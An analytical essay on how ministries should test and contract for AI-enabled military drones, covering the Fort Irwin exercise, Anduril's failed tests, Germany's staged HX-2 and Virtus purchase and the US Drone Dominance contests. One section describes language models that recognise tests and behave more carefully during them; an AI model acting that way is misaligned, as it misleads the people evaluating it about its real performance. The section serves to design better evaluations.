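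The exercise produced less evidence about AI than its publicity suggested. According to ifeng, soldiers flew the drones for at most half their maximum endurance, with no full autonomy and no AI assistance, to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. Some models may have been exceptions, since DefenseScoop mentions that some drones could track targets automatically. Flights without AI can only test the batteries, radios and airframe. A buyer paying extra for the AI needs flights with it on, and some with it off for comparison.

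The clearest gain was in planning. ifeng reports that new data-sharing technology cut by two thirds the time Scott needed to plan a mission and pass on the orders. That is one officer's experience, and a buyer would want to know whether the faster plans were as good as the slower ones. Testers could give several staffs the same missions, let only some of the staffs use the new software, and have officers score the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. According to ifeng, the Journal also credits AI with much faster intelligence analysis, but in American operations generally, not at Fort Irwin.

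Trials with ordinary users also show how much of a product's advertised performance remains after soldiers have carried it on a day's march. On their first day, the scouts tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. They arrived exhausted and decided to carry only two batteries from then on. A ministry that counts only hits per shot would miss this, so it should also count hits per mission, with soldiers carrying their full normal load.

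Users' training before the trial affects the result as much as the terrain does. Teledyne FLIR, which makes another of the drones, told DefenseScoop that it had had very little time to train the operators. A soldier reported set-up times of up to ten minutes and a 30-second lag, and the company questioned both. The Army had kept suppliers out of the training area, which made it hard for them to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake. This was sensible because the supplier's engineers won't be there in a war. But the ministry should decide on the training beforehand, give the operators as much as future recruits will get, and record what they do. If trained soldiers still keep making the same mistake, it should count against the drone.

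A trial of military AI has to test the soldier and the software together. The US military required a person to take an active part in every AI-enabled decision by Anduril's drone, but a person who trusts the software too much adds little protection. Testers can measure this excess trust by planting some wrong suggestions, such as a tractor marked as a tank, and counting how many the operators reject. They should also randomly assign similar soldiers to work with or without the drone, then compare the two groups. Anduril says a brigade with its Ghost X drone performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without it. Before relying on that figure, a buyer would have to know what counted as effective and whether the units were otherwise alike.

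The opposing force in a trial has to be free to act as it chooses. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) describes a full-time opposing force at Fort Irwin that subjects visiting units to jamming and disinformation. In July the force played the Chinese army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which also summarises the Journal's report. Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander at the exercise, said that an opponent who could act freely was more demanding than a script.

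Anduril says that Russian jamming early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. With a pass mark of 8 hits in 20, the ministry would reject a drone with a 15% hit rate more than 99% of the time. But the testers have to use jammers in the trial to expose this weakness.

A trial of an AI system also needs data that the system has not seen before. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave unexpectedly. Testers should therefore choose targets, camouflage and decoys that the supplier has never seen. A hospital can test a system on scans from its own machines and patients. If the developer trained the system on the test cases, a high score may show only that the system has memorised them.

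### Testers who do not gain from a pass

The supplier and the official who championed the purchase both want the system to pass, so the people who set the conditions, count the hits and decide which flights are void should have no stake in the result. The supplier can watch the trial and get the data afterwards.

At Fort Irwin, the Army Test and Evaluation Command combined soldiers' opinions with data logs from NGC2 to find out why things went wrong. The command calls its staff independent evaluators, and they also share their findings with developers after each experiment to improve the next version. This feedback is useful, but someone who has spent a year helping to improve a product may find it hard to fail it, so a ministry should have different people run the deciding trial.

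Independent testers don't have to repeat every test. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) calls for strong independent testing and for validated evidence from engineering tests to count towards the operational verdict earlier. Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct the Pentagon's operational test office, which the department has since cut. The ministry could count some of the supplier's flights towards its 29 if independent testers had agreed the conditions and seen every flight, including the failures.

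A trial that is also a showcase puts pressure on everyone involved. The Army invited reporters to Fort Irwin to see its "AI-enabled battlefield", and Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said the exercise was also meant to check suppliers' claims. During the final attack, three helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace as a swarm of five small drones. Controllers therefore recalled the drones, and the officials missed one of the few chances to see the new equipment in use.

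### Anduril's failed tests

In November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Anduril Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards, as Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists other failures reported by the Wall Street Journal. In May, more than a dozen drone boats shut down because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical fault damaged an uncrewed fighter's engine before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire.

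In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes Anduril's reply that "we do fail … a lot". The company said that it runs thousands of tests a year and that tests are the right place for faults to surface. In one Altius trial, it found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. It fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. A Semafor journalist sympathised, writing in *Anduril CEO* that if occasional test failures are the worst charge against the company, it is doing very well.

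The company is right about development tests. If a product never fails them, they are too easy, and a buyer who punishes every crash encourages suppliers to run easier ones. But when a trial decides an order, a failure has to count against the product, so the two kinds of test need separate records.

A buyer also can't learn from the reply how reliable the drone is. A spokesperson said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not establish how many flights had failed. Two failures in 61 comparable flights would be enough to show at least 90% reliability, but two in 20 would show only about 72%. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, under a contract for testing, training and support. Some of those drones may be for further tests, but the purchase evidently didn't depend on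 the result of that day's flight.

Anduril also argues that an 85% solution now is better than a perfect one that comes too late. That may be true when delay is harmful, but someone still has to show that the drone on offer meets the 85% standard.

### Fixing the version, and testing again after changes

At Fort Irwin, a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers launch drones of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder, Shawn Theiss, told the Journal that his drones usually take off within three minutes, but that those in the exercise were more than three years old and their batteries may have weakened. If he is right, the Army learned something useful about how the drones age, but less about the ones it might buy today.

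The ministry should record the exact airframe, battery, radio, ground station, software, AI model and settings it tests. The supplier can give the testers a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The ministry can then check that the drones it receives run the version that passed. If the AI runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier has to keep that version unchanged during the trial.

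When a supplier repairs a fault in the middle of a trial, the count has to start again, because the earlier successes belong to the old version just as the failure does. A drone that crashes on its twentieth flight, is repaired and then flies well once has one success towards the 29 required, not 20.

Software keeps changing after purchase. In 2024, the US Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships while they were at sea. Schmidt and Guertin warn that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can objectively assess it, and that one faulty update can cause failures across linked systems. The National Academies say that testers should check a retrained model under both the old conditions and the new ones. A model retrained to find vehicles in snow, for example, may have become worse at finding them in sand.

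A full trial after every update would leave the army with old software. The ministry could agree a list like this one with the supplier beforehand.

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New maps, or a different screen layout | Replay of recorded flights, plus a short check with users |
| AI model retrained on new data | Replay, plus a short flight trial in old and new conditions |
| New battery, camera or radio | Flights in the conditions that affect that part |
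| Different underlying AI model, or less human control | The full trial |
| Many small changes since the last full trial | The full trial, on a date fixed in advance |

The last row is there because a supplier can change almost the whole system without any single change looking important.

Short flight trials are poor at detecting a modest decline. If an update cuts the hit rate from 50% to 40%, the drone will still hit at least 8 times in 20 shots 58% of the time. Replaying thousands of recorded images can reveal smaller changes in how well the software identifies targets, but a recording can't show what would have happened if the new software had flown the drone somewhere else. Simulations can show this, and Schmidt and Guertin want more of them, but they warn that an inaccurate simulation gives over-optimistic results and that simulation cannot fully replace real-world trials.

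### Systems that can recognise a test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the same test would have given the same clean result. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a large language model may also behave differently during a test without anyone intending it, because a tidy, artificial task looks different from real work. The written reasoning of such models has sometimes included statements that they were probably being tested.

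If an AI system is more careful when it recognises a test, a trial overstates its performance in use by an unknown amount, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Twenty-nine successes out of 29, for example, give 95% confidence that the system succeeds at least 90% of the time, but only in tests.

The remedy is to make the test hard for the model to tell from ordinary work. A company that wants AI to answer its customers can mix invented complaints with real ones and score both. Testers can also run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and compare the results. They can read any reasoning the model writes down, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also compare the trial score with results from the first weeks of a pilot.

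The supplier of the software that guides the ministry's drones can tune it to a familiar test range, even if the software is too simple to reason about tests. The testers should therefore move the targets and choose some of the sites at the last moment.

### What a small trial cannot show

A trial of 50 prototypes is weak evidence of how well factory-made drones will work. Skilled engineers may have built each prototype by hand, and the production line may use other parts and less experienced workers. If a fault affects one production drone in a hundred, even a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it, and an order of 5,000 would include about 50 drones with the fault. At 11 batteries per drone, the number the scouts started with, the army would also need 55,000 batteries for that order.

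A trial of a few drones also can't show how thousands will operate together. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs that could interfere with each other, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. The drones would compete for radio frequencies and airspace. At Fort Irwin, soldiers already had to fit their flights into short windows because other aircraft needed the airspace. Many drones running identical software can also fail at the same moment for the same reason, as Anduril's boats did. The ministry can simulate some of this, and it can fly the first few hundred production drones together before it orders the rest.

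The enemy's response is harder still to test. "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent", Schmidt and Guertin write, and they want systems that their makers can change quickly when the opponent does something new. Anduril's early Ghost drones struggled against Russian jamming, and the company redesigned them with help from Ukrainian users. The resulting Ghost X reached the front in December 2023, nearly two years after the invasion. A trial can give some idea of how quickly a supplier would respond to new jamming. The testers could change the jamming halfway through, without warning, and time how long the supplier takes to get the drones hitting their targets again.

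## Writing a commitment that trial results unlock

Even a well-designed trial protects the ministry only if the contract doesn't commit it to most of the order before the result is in. This takes several contract terms, each of which guards against a different mistake and has its own drawback.

### The terms of a staged contract

The ministry starts with a small firm order, which it has to pay for whatever happens. If the drones prove useless, it loses the price of a few hundred instead of 5,000, but it pays more per drone because the supplier spreads its set-up costs over fewer of them. The firm order should cover what the trial and the first training courses will use up, and little else. A German tender for military equipment on TED (2024), the EU's site for public contracts, splits a framework agreement of just over four years this way. The supplier had to deliver the firm part by November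 2024, while the army could take up options in the variable part until June 2028.

The rest of the order should be an option at a price both sides agree before the trial. In the running example, the drones cost 100,000 each and are worth 180,000 each if they work. Without an agreed price, a supplier that has passed the only trial could ask for nearly 180,000, and the ministry would still gain slightly by paying. Fixing the price beforehand lets the ministry keep the gain from drones that work. The supplier will charge something for the option because it bears the risk that wages and parts become more expensive. To limit that risk, the option needs an expiry date and perhaps a link to inflation. If prices fall instead, the ministry can let the option lapse and bargain again.

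A spending cap limits how much officials can order before somebody reviews the whole purchase. It stops a contract from growing through many small orders that nobody adds up. It may also lose the ministry a volume discount and delay purchases in an emergency. But a cap doesn't ensure quality, since officials could spend the full amount on drones that had never passed a trial.

The contract therefore also has to require proof of a passed trial before each call-off, meaning each order the ministry places under the framework. If the clause says only "after successful testing", the parties may argue about what success means. A better clause names the version, the pass mark, who signs the result and when it expires. The drawback is delay, because the production line may stand idle while the testers finish.

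Under a renewed-approval clause, people outside the programme must approve the next stage even after the drones pass the trial. They can ask whether the army still needs the drones and whether the price is fair. The budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, showed the value of such a review in February 2026, when it stopped a proposal for a laser weapon because members wanted a wider look at the market. According to taz's *Bundeswehr entscheidet über Drohnen*, they had heard that the Netherlands bought a 100-kilowatt demonstrator for €190 million, while Germany planned to spend €462 million on a 60-kilowatt one. But outsiders can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the trial, a risk that a supplier can't remove by building a better drone.

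A right to withdraw lets the ministry end the contract if the drones never qualify. Without it, the ministry might owe compensation for drones it no longer wants. To recover money already spent, the ministry also needs a refund clause. In the earlier calculation, a refund of 450 out of 500 made it better to commit at once. Suppliers will raise their price for either right, and more for the refund.

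Technical-change clauses let the supplier replace a camera or an AI model without a new tender, so that the army doesn't receive an obsolete drone in the contract's last year. They also make it easy for the supplier to deliver an untested product under a contract that a tested one unlocked. The ministry should tie these clauses to the list of retests it agreed with the supplier before the trial.

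All these rights are more useful if the ministry has a second supplier, because its threat to withdraw is then credible and it can hold repeated competitions. But the ministry must also pay for two trials, two sets of spare parts and two training courses.

The same terms work for software. A hospital could license scan-reading software for one department, fix the price per scan for the others, and require the software to pass a trial on the hospital's own patients' scans before each extension of the license.

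### What American law requires

Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, contains some of these terms. Defense officials may pay for a prototype under a flexible agreement instead of an ordinary procurement contract, and that agreement may provide for a later production order. They can place the order without a new competition if they chose the prototype's makers competitively and the makers completed the project successfully. A prototype project can be a pilot of commercial technology, so AI software may qualify.

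The department itself decides whether a prototype project has succeeded. Unless the agreement defines success beforehand, officials can unlock production by declaring the project complete.

Larger sums need more senior approval. The sums include all options, so officials can't avoid scrutiny by keeping the firm commitment small. If a prototype project is expected to cost more than $100 million, the head of the buying office must find in writing that using this authority is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the finding must concern critical national security objectives, and the defence committees of Congress must have 30 days' notice. A production order above $100 million that follows a prototype needs a similar national-security finding, but officials may notify the committees when they place the order. None of these steps requires the committees to agree, although Congress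 still controls the budget.

Section 4004 of the U.S. Code, *Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units*, allows certain research contracts to include an option for initial units. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, officials may buy only the smallest number they need to hold a timely competition for the next contract, and the option can't run for more than two years or exceed $100 million in 2017 dollars.

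Major systems then go through low-rate initial production, the small batches made before full production. Section 4231 of the U.S. Code, *Major systems*, covers how many units these batches may contain. As PolicyRisk explains, the normal quantity is the smallest that supplies production-like units for operational tests, sets up an initial production base and lets the factory speed up after successful testing. If the quantity exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Pentagon has to tell Congress why. For a planned order of 5,000 drones, it would have to explain any initial quantity above 500.

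Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, requires operational testing before a major programme can move beyond low-rate production into full production. Before that step, section 4172, *Major systems and munitions programs*, also requires a major munition programme or a missile programme to complete realistic tests of its lethality and submit a report on them.

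Section 4172 requires the Pentagon to complete and report the lethality tests but sets no minimum score, so a weapon could go into full production after a poor result. Section 4171 covers only major programmes, so it may not apply to a smaller drone purchase. If it doesn't, the buyer has to write the operational test and its pass mark into the agreement.

### Germany's purchase of HX-2 and Virtus

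Germany used nearly all of these terms in one 2026 purchase of loitering munitions. These drones circle over an area until an operator assigns them a target, then crash into it and explode. The HX-2, from the Munich start-up Helsing, weighs 12 kilograms and has a range of up to 100 kilometres, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Virtus, from Stark Defence in Berlin, weighs up to 33 kilograms and can fly up to 130 kilometres. Both use AI to recognise targets.

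The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, paid for trials first. In April 2025 it announced two contracts for "a large number" of loitering munitions, which combat troops would receive early and test (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*).

Accounts of the trials conflict. IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist group, collected the critical ones just before parliament voted. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the drones flew without live warheads and that the tests covered accuracy, software and operator training. According to *Bild*, a Stark drone missed its target several times and one drone crashed in a wood. The *Financial Times* also reported problems in trials with the British military. In December, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the Bundeswehr, rejected claims of poor performance. According to *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone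 Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova), he said both systems had hit their targets more than 90% of the time in recent tests. None of these reports gives the number of flights, so both sides' claims are hard to weigh.

The arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, a third bidder, could not produce a working demonstrator for the tests and missed the first round of orders, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

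Ukrainian soldiers had also used the HX-2 at the front, with mixed results. IMI quotes a report in *Welt* that one unit achieved a hit or near-hit in about 40% of its missions. Nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or a technical fault. About 15% were shot down or failed to track their targets. Bloomberg, citing a Bundeswehr presentation and people familiar with the matter, reported that the HX-2 had trouble taking off in tests by another Ukrainian regiment. It also lacked the AI components meant to let it fly without a pilot. Ukraine held off on new orders. Helsing called the first officially documented hit rate encouraging and said it was too early to draw conclusions from the front.

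Breuer's 90% comes from tests and the Ukrainian 40% from a battlefield with jamming, so both can be true. Neither figure describes exactly what Germany ordered. MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“* reports that the Bundeswehr set its own requirements and will get different versions, which therefore no longer count as combat-proven. The German versions needed their own full trial, regardless of the results in Ukraine.

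In February 2026 the defence ministry asked the budget committee to approve seven-year framework agreements worth more than €4.3 billion. The first firm order would be €536 million, or about €268 million for each company. Both drones were still in development. According to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*, the ministry considered the need so urgent that demonstrations from late 2025 had to be enough. On 25 February the committee approved the first order but attached conditions to the rest. Kurier's *Deutsche Bundeswehr bekommt "Kamikaze-Drohnen"* quotes these conditions from the committee's resolution, and they amount to three stages.

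| Stage | Amount for each supplier | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| First firm order | About €268 million | The vote of 25 February 2026 |
| Further call-offs | Up to €1 billion in total | Proof of completed qualification and readiness for series production, and the committee's explicit consent |
| Anything beyond that | More than €1 billion | A new submission with updated needs, a market analysis, a price check and proof of performance, and a separate vote |

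The cap affected Stark much more than Helsing. IMI gives contract ceilings of €2.86 billion for Stark and €1.46 billion for Helsing, so a limit of €1 billion each cut Stark's ceiling by 65% and Helsing's by 32%. The committee can vote to allow more.

The ministry must also report on progress, starting six months after the vote. It can withdraw unilaterally if a supplier doesn't provide the required proof of qualification. The contracts also contain termination criteria and innovation clauses, which are meant to keep pace with drone development. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, said after a committee meeting that nobody knows whether drones will still dominate the war in Ukraine in five years, which is a good reason not to fix seven years of orders at the start.

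The Left party opposed the purchase and doubted that either drone was ready for series production. Both the Left and the Greens also objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. The ministry replied that both manufacturers had shown the required maturity in tests, and Pistorius said that Thiel's share was below 10% and gave him no say in operations. The next vote could reopen both arguments, but a trial can settle only whether the drones are ready.

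Soon afterwards, in April, the committee approved a third framework agreement, this one with Rheinmetall, for up to almost €2.4 billion, with a firm order of almost €300 million, according to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. The ministry said it had held all the manufacturers to the same standard of maturity. If so, Rheinmetall had caught up within a few months. Under the contract, qualification would start in the second quarter of 2026 and deliveries in the first half of 2027, according to Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* (2026). Having a third supplier makes it easier for the ministry to drop one of the other two.

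### From the live-warhead tests to the next order

Stark and the warhead maker TDW had fired a Virtus drone with a live warhead in December 2025, which STARK (2025) called a major milestone. This was a manufacturers' demonstration, so the Bundeswehr could not count it as proof. In the official tests, the drones had to hit set targets reliably and the warheads had to work properly.

The Virtus finished this phase at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, both at the Bundeswehr's test centre in Meppen, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). hartpunkt called the campaign a success in the headline of *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The Bundeswehr did not publish the number of launches or the hit rates. Both one hit from one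 launch and 29 hits from 29 launches could be called a success, but only the second would be good evidence of reliability.

The Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25% in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). That is far below Breuer's 90%, but it may be good enough. Josef Kranawetvogl, a Stark manager, told the German news agency dpa that a Virtus costs less than €100,000 and that drones normally attack in groups of two to four, Rhein-Zeitung reports. If each drone has an independent 25% chance of hitting, four drones have a 68% chance of at least one hit and cost less than €400,000, while a tank costs several million. But jamming could stop all four at once, which would lower the real chance.

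The planned hit rate also affects the size of the order. To hit 1,000 targets, the army would need about 4,000 drones at a 25% hit rate but only about 1,100 at 90%. So before voting on thousands more drones, the committee could consider the actual test results as well as a certificate that the drones have qualified.

The February announcements made Germany's purchases seem clearer than they are. The ministry said then that the approved contracts would supply enough drones to equip the German brigade in Lithuania by early 2027. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* put the first order at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses. As late as September, Kranawetvogl said that a first batch worth €275 million would go to Lithuania. But in November Großwald, citing hartpunkt, reported that the firm orders so far covered only munitions for qualification,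 because the committee had forbidden buying series drones before qualification.

The February figures most likely described what the first stage would deliver if all went well, while the ministry could initially order only the drones it needed for testing. Stark's own announcement supports this. The company said it would deliver several thousand drones within two years of successful qualification, with the first deliveries in 2026 (STARK, 2026). The early deliveries could then be for tests and training, and most of the brigade's drones would follow.

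At €270 million for 2,200 drones, each Virtus would cost about €123,000, more than the price Kranawetvogl quoted. The difference may pay for development, tests or ground equipment. It is unclear whether the brigade's drones fall under the €268 million that the committee has already approved for each firm. If they do, qualification would be enough to release them. If they need a further call-off, the committee would have to vote again.

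The brigade is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027. If qualification finished at the end of 2026 and Stark took its full two years to deliver, the last of its drones would arrive at the end of 2028, a year after that deadline.

In early October, hartpunkt reported in *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) that the integrated proof of both systems was almost complete. Qualification was still under way in mid-November, and series orders depended on it. Two weeks earlier, the budget committee had approved six Bundeswehr projects, but Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) reported no further order for loitering munitions.

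By mid-November the committee's condition had therefore held for almost nine months, although the ministry had given the purchase its highest priority and a brigade was waiting. This is encouraging evidence for staged contracts, but it would be stronger if the condition had held after a failed test. Nobody yet knows how many of the eventual drones will work.

The German contracts also show that a gate doesn't have to stop all other work. Development, testing, qualification and preparations for service partly overlap, and future users take part in the tests. This concurrency stops before series production, where mistakes are most expensive to correct.

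### Building a factory on an option

A supplier can object that no firm can build a factory when the buyer holds only an option to purchase. Banks want firm orders, and the supplier has to pay for machines and workers long before the trial ends. If the supplier waits for the result before building, the ministry loses much of the time that staging was supposed to save.

The ministry's example shows that the objection is serious. Suppose the factory costs 50 million, and each drone sells for 20,000 more than it costs to make. A first order of 500 drones brings in 10 million towards the factory, and the other 4,500 would bring in 90 million. The ministry's imperfect trial has a 62% chance of ending in a pass. If the supplier builds at once, it gains an average of 10 + 0.62 × 90 − 50, or about 16 million, but it has a 38% chance of losing 40 million. A large company might accept that risk, but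 a start-up might not survive the loss.

Requiring renewed approval after a successful trial makes the supplier's gamble worse. If the supplier thinks a committee would refuse one order in three even after a pass, its expected income drops to about 47 million, and it shouldn't build.

One reply is to pay for the trial. Income from prototypes can keep a supplier's engineers employed without a production order, but it doesn't pay for a factory. The Bundeswehr's 2025 contracts partly took this approach. The ministry pays for drones it will use up in tests, which it needs anyway.

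The ministry could also promise a minimum order. In this example, the supplier would need to sell 2,500 drones, half the planned total, to recover the cost of its factory. If the ministry promised to buy that many and the drones failed, it would have paid 250 million for useless weapons. A minimum order makes sense for the few hundred drones that training and testing will use, but one large enough to finance the whole factory would remove most of the protection that the stages were meant to give.

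Promising a payment towards the factory if the drones fail is much cheaper. Covering the supplier's full loss of 40 million would cost the ministry 15 million on average. In the earlier calculation with a delay cost of 100, halving the delay on the main order was worth about 24 million, which is more than the promise would cost. If the delay cost were only 20, the time saved would be worth about 5 million, and the ministry should let the supplier wait.

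A supplier whose losses are fully covered has less reason to admit that its drone isn't ready. Even without such cover, Packard's plant manager signed knowing that he would deliver late. If the ministry covers only half the loss, the supplier still risks 20 million of its own, and the promise costs the ministry less than 8 million on average. The ministry can also insist on owning any machines it has paid for.

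The ministry can similarly pay in advance for long-lead parts, the components that take longest to arrive. Ordering cameras, motors or warheads before the trial result is in lets production start sooner if the drone passes. The ministry should choose parts that also fit the second supplier's drone or that it can resell, because buying parts that fit only one unproven design amounts to placing an early production order.

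American law also provides some bridging money. According to PolicyRisk's summary of section 4424, after a successful prototype a military service may move up to $50 million of available procurement funds into low-rate production while it waits for the full budget. It may do this only once for each system and for no more than two years. At $100,000 a drone, $50 million would pay for 500 drones. Because the money comes only after a prototype has succeeded, it doesn't help a supplier that has to build before its trial.

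Some suppliers don't need such help. Dietmar Bartsch, who handles the defence budget for the Left party on the committee, objected to public development money for firms that investors had already made rich. Stark, founded in 2024, had 750 employees by September 2026, production sites in Britain, Sweden and Greece, and two more plants near Kyiv. It also had other European customers, so its factories didn't depend only on German orders. The ministry should therefore ask a supplier to show what it can't finance itself before offering to cover a loss. But a smaller firm without wealthy investors may have the better drone and still be unable to build it, and a contract that leaves all the risk with suppliers would favour the richest bidder.

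Software suppliers have a weaker case for support because they don't need a production line to serve another hospital or army unit. They may have to rent more computers and hire support staff, but they can usually do both in steps as customers exercise their options.

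## Repeated competitions with growing orders

A supplier that builds a factory in reliance on an option risks its money on one trial. The ministry can reduce that risk by holding a short contest every few months. After each contest, it buys drones from the best performers, starting with a modest batch and ordering more each round. Losers can improve their drones and compete again, and newcomers can enter in any round.

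### How a contest changes the mistakes

In the earlier trial with a pass mark of 8 hits in 20 shots, a working drone failed 13% of the time through bad luck. If the ministry holds only one trial, it loses that drone for good. If the supplier can return six months later, the same drone will fail both trials less than 2% of the time, so the mistake usually delays it by only six months. A useless drone that passes by luck also does less harm, because it wins only one round's order.

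A contest also gives the ministry more chances to find a good design. Suppose each design independently has a 30% chance of working. A ministry that looks at ten designs then has a 97% chance of seeing at least one working drone.

A ranking always produces a winner, even if every drone is useless. Among ten useless drones, there is a 66% chance that at least one scores 8 hits. The ministry should keep a fixed pass mark alongside the ranking and make winners compete again before they get a larger order. A given useless drone would reach the mark twice only about 1% of the time.

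### The Drone Dominance Program

The United States is trying this approach with the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to spend over two years on small attack drones that crash into their targets. A soldier usually steers such a drone through its camera. In February 2026 the War Department announced four contests, called Gauntlets. From the first to the last, the number of winners would fall from 12 to five, the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would drop from $5,000 to $2,300.

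West and Metz (2026), the two officials in charge, explained the reasoning in their prepared Senate testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*. Each phase would be independent, so that new companies could enter along the way, and would test the drones in harder conditions than the one before.

| Contest | Order planned | Target price per drone | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet I, February–March 2026 | 30,000 | $5,000 | 11 companies |
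| Gauntlet II, August–September 2026 | About 60,000 | At most $5,500 (long range) or $4,500 (close quarters) | 9 companies, one of them in both categories |
| Gauntlet III, spring 2027 | More than in Gauntlet II | Lower, on the original plan | Fewer, on the original plan |
| Gauntlet IV, from August 2027 | 150,000 | $2,300, later raised to about $3,000 | 3 to 5 planned |

The first order was worth about $150 million, so if every drone in it had proved useless, the Pentagon would have lost about a seventh of the program's budget. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon could award just 3 vendors for biggest phase of Drone Dominance* describes an early price schedule that put the last order at $345 million, nearly a third of the budget. By then the department should know far more about what it is buying.

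Prices have not fallen as planned. The projected orders for Gauntlet II came to about $5,000 a drone, the same as in the first round, though the second-round drones had to fly further and could not use Chinese motors or batteries. With $1.1 billion, the department could buy the 340,000 drones it mentioned in February only if they cost an average of about $3,200 each. It could buy 200,000, the target West and Metz gave the same month, at an average of $5,500.

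### Gauntlet I

About 25 companies brought drones to Fort Benning in Georgia. Roughly 100 military operators received two hours' training on each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. They then had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away and carry out urban search-and-destroy missions. Evaluators scored accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. The operators judged whether they would take each drone into battle, and officials assessed how many drones each company could build.

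Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points out of 100. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. Neros, a Californian start-up, came second with 87.5. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* shows that six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73, with only 0.3 points between eighth place and eleventh.

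Such small gaps mean little because each team used up only ten drones. If one drone hits 60% of the time and another hits 50%, the worse drone will do at least as well as the better one in about four out of ten contests with ten shots each. Luck may well have decided which companies won the last few orders. The department limited the effect of luck by keeping the orders fairly equal, from at most 2,500 drones for first place down to 1,500 for eleventh. It had planned for up to 12 winners but stopped at the eleventh, which had exactly 70 points, so it may also have applied a pass mark.

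The organisers did not test the drones at night or against jamming in this round. That was defensible for a first order of this size, as long as the next, larger order depended on tests of both.

### Gauntlet II

The second round began with a qualifier at Camp Grayling in Michigan from 8 to 19 June. Forty-nine companies entered 79 designs, and each company brought 20 drones. The companies paid their own expenses and used their own pilots. Officials judged performance, ease of use and the ability to produce at scale, and chose 19 companies to advance (Terrill, 2026, *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry*).

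Those 19 then faced a production test, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Each company received a fixed-price order for 120 attack drones, with ground stations, night-vision systems and munitions. The companies had about five weeks to build everything and had to deliver it at least two weeks before the contest. Any company whose delivery was late or incomplete would be disqualified.

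At Fort Carson in Colorado, military operators had four days' training instead of two hours. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that they flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. That is about 80 flights per model. If each flight had been a separate shot at a target, the 50% drone would have matched the 60% drone only about one time in nine, so the department had better reason to give the leaders much larger orders.

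Perennial Autonomy won the long-range contest, ahead of Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters contest, ahead of Orqa, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. Six of these nine companies had not won an order in March. The list of qualifiers in Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* shows that Hyperscale was new and that Swarm, Orqa, XTEND and Vector had entered Gauntlet I and lost. Perennial had not competed under its own name, but it has ties to Napatree, which came third in March. Skycutter, which won by a wide margin in March, came fourth at long range. A buyer who had given the whole programme to the March winners would have missed more than half of the September winners. This is the best evidence so far for repeating the contest, although the ranking changed partly because the missions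 changed.

Officials also reported a big technical improvement. All 11 models in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet I. Some of this improvement is probably real, but the June qualifier had already removed the weakest entrants, the operators had more training, and a model may have needed only one successful flight to count as reaching 15 kilometres.

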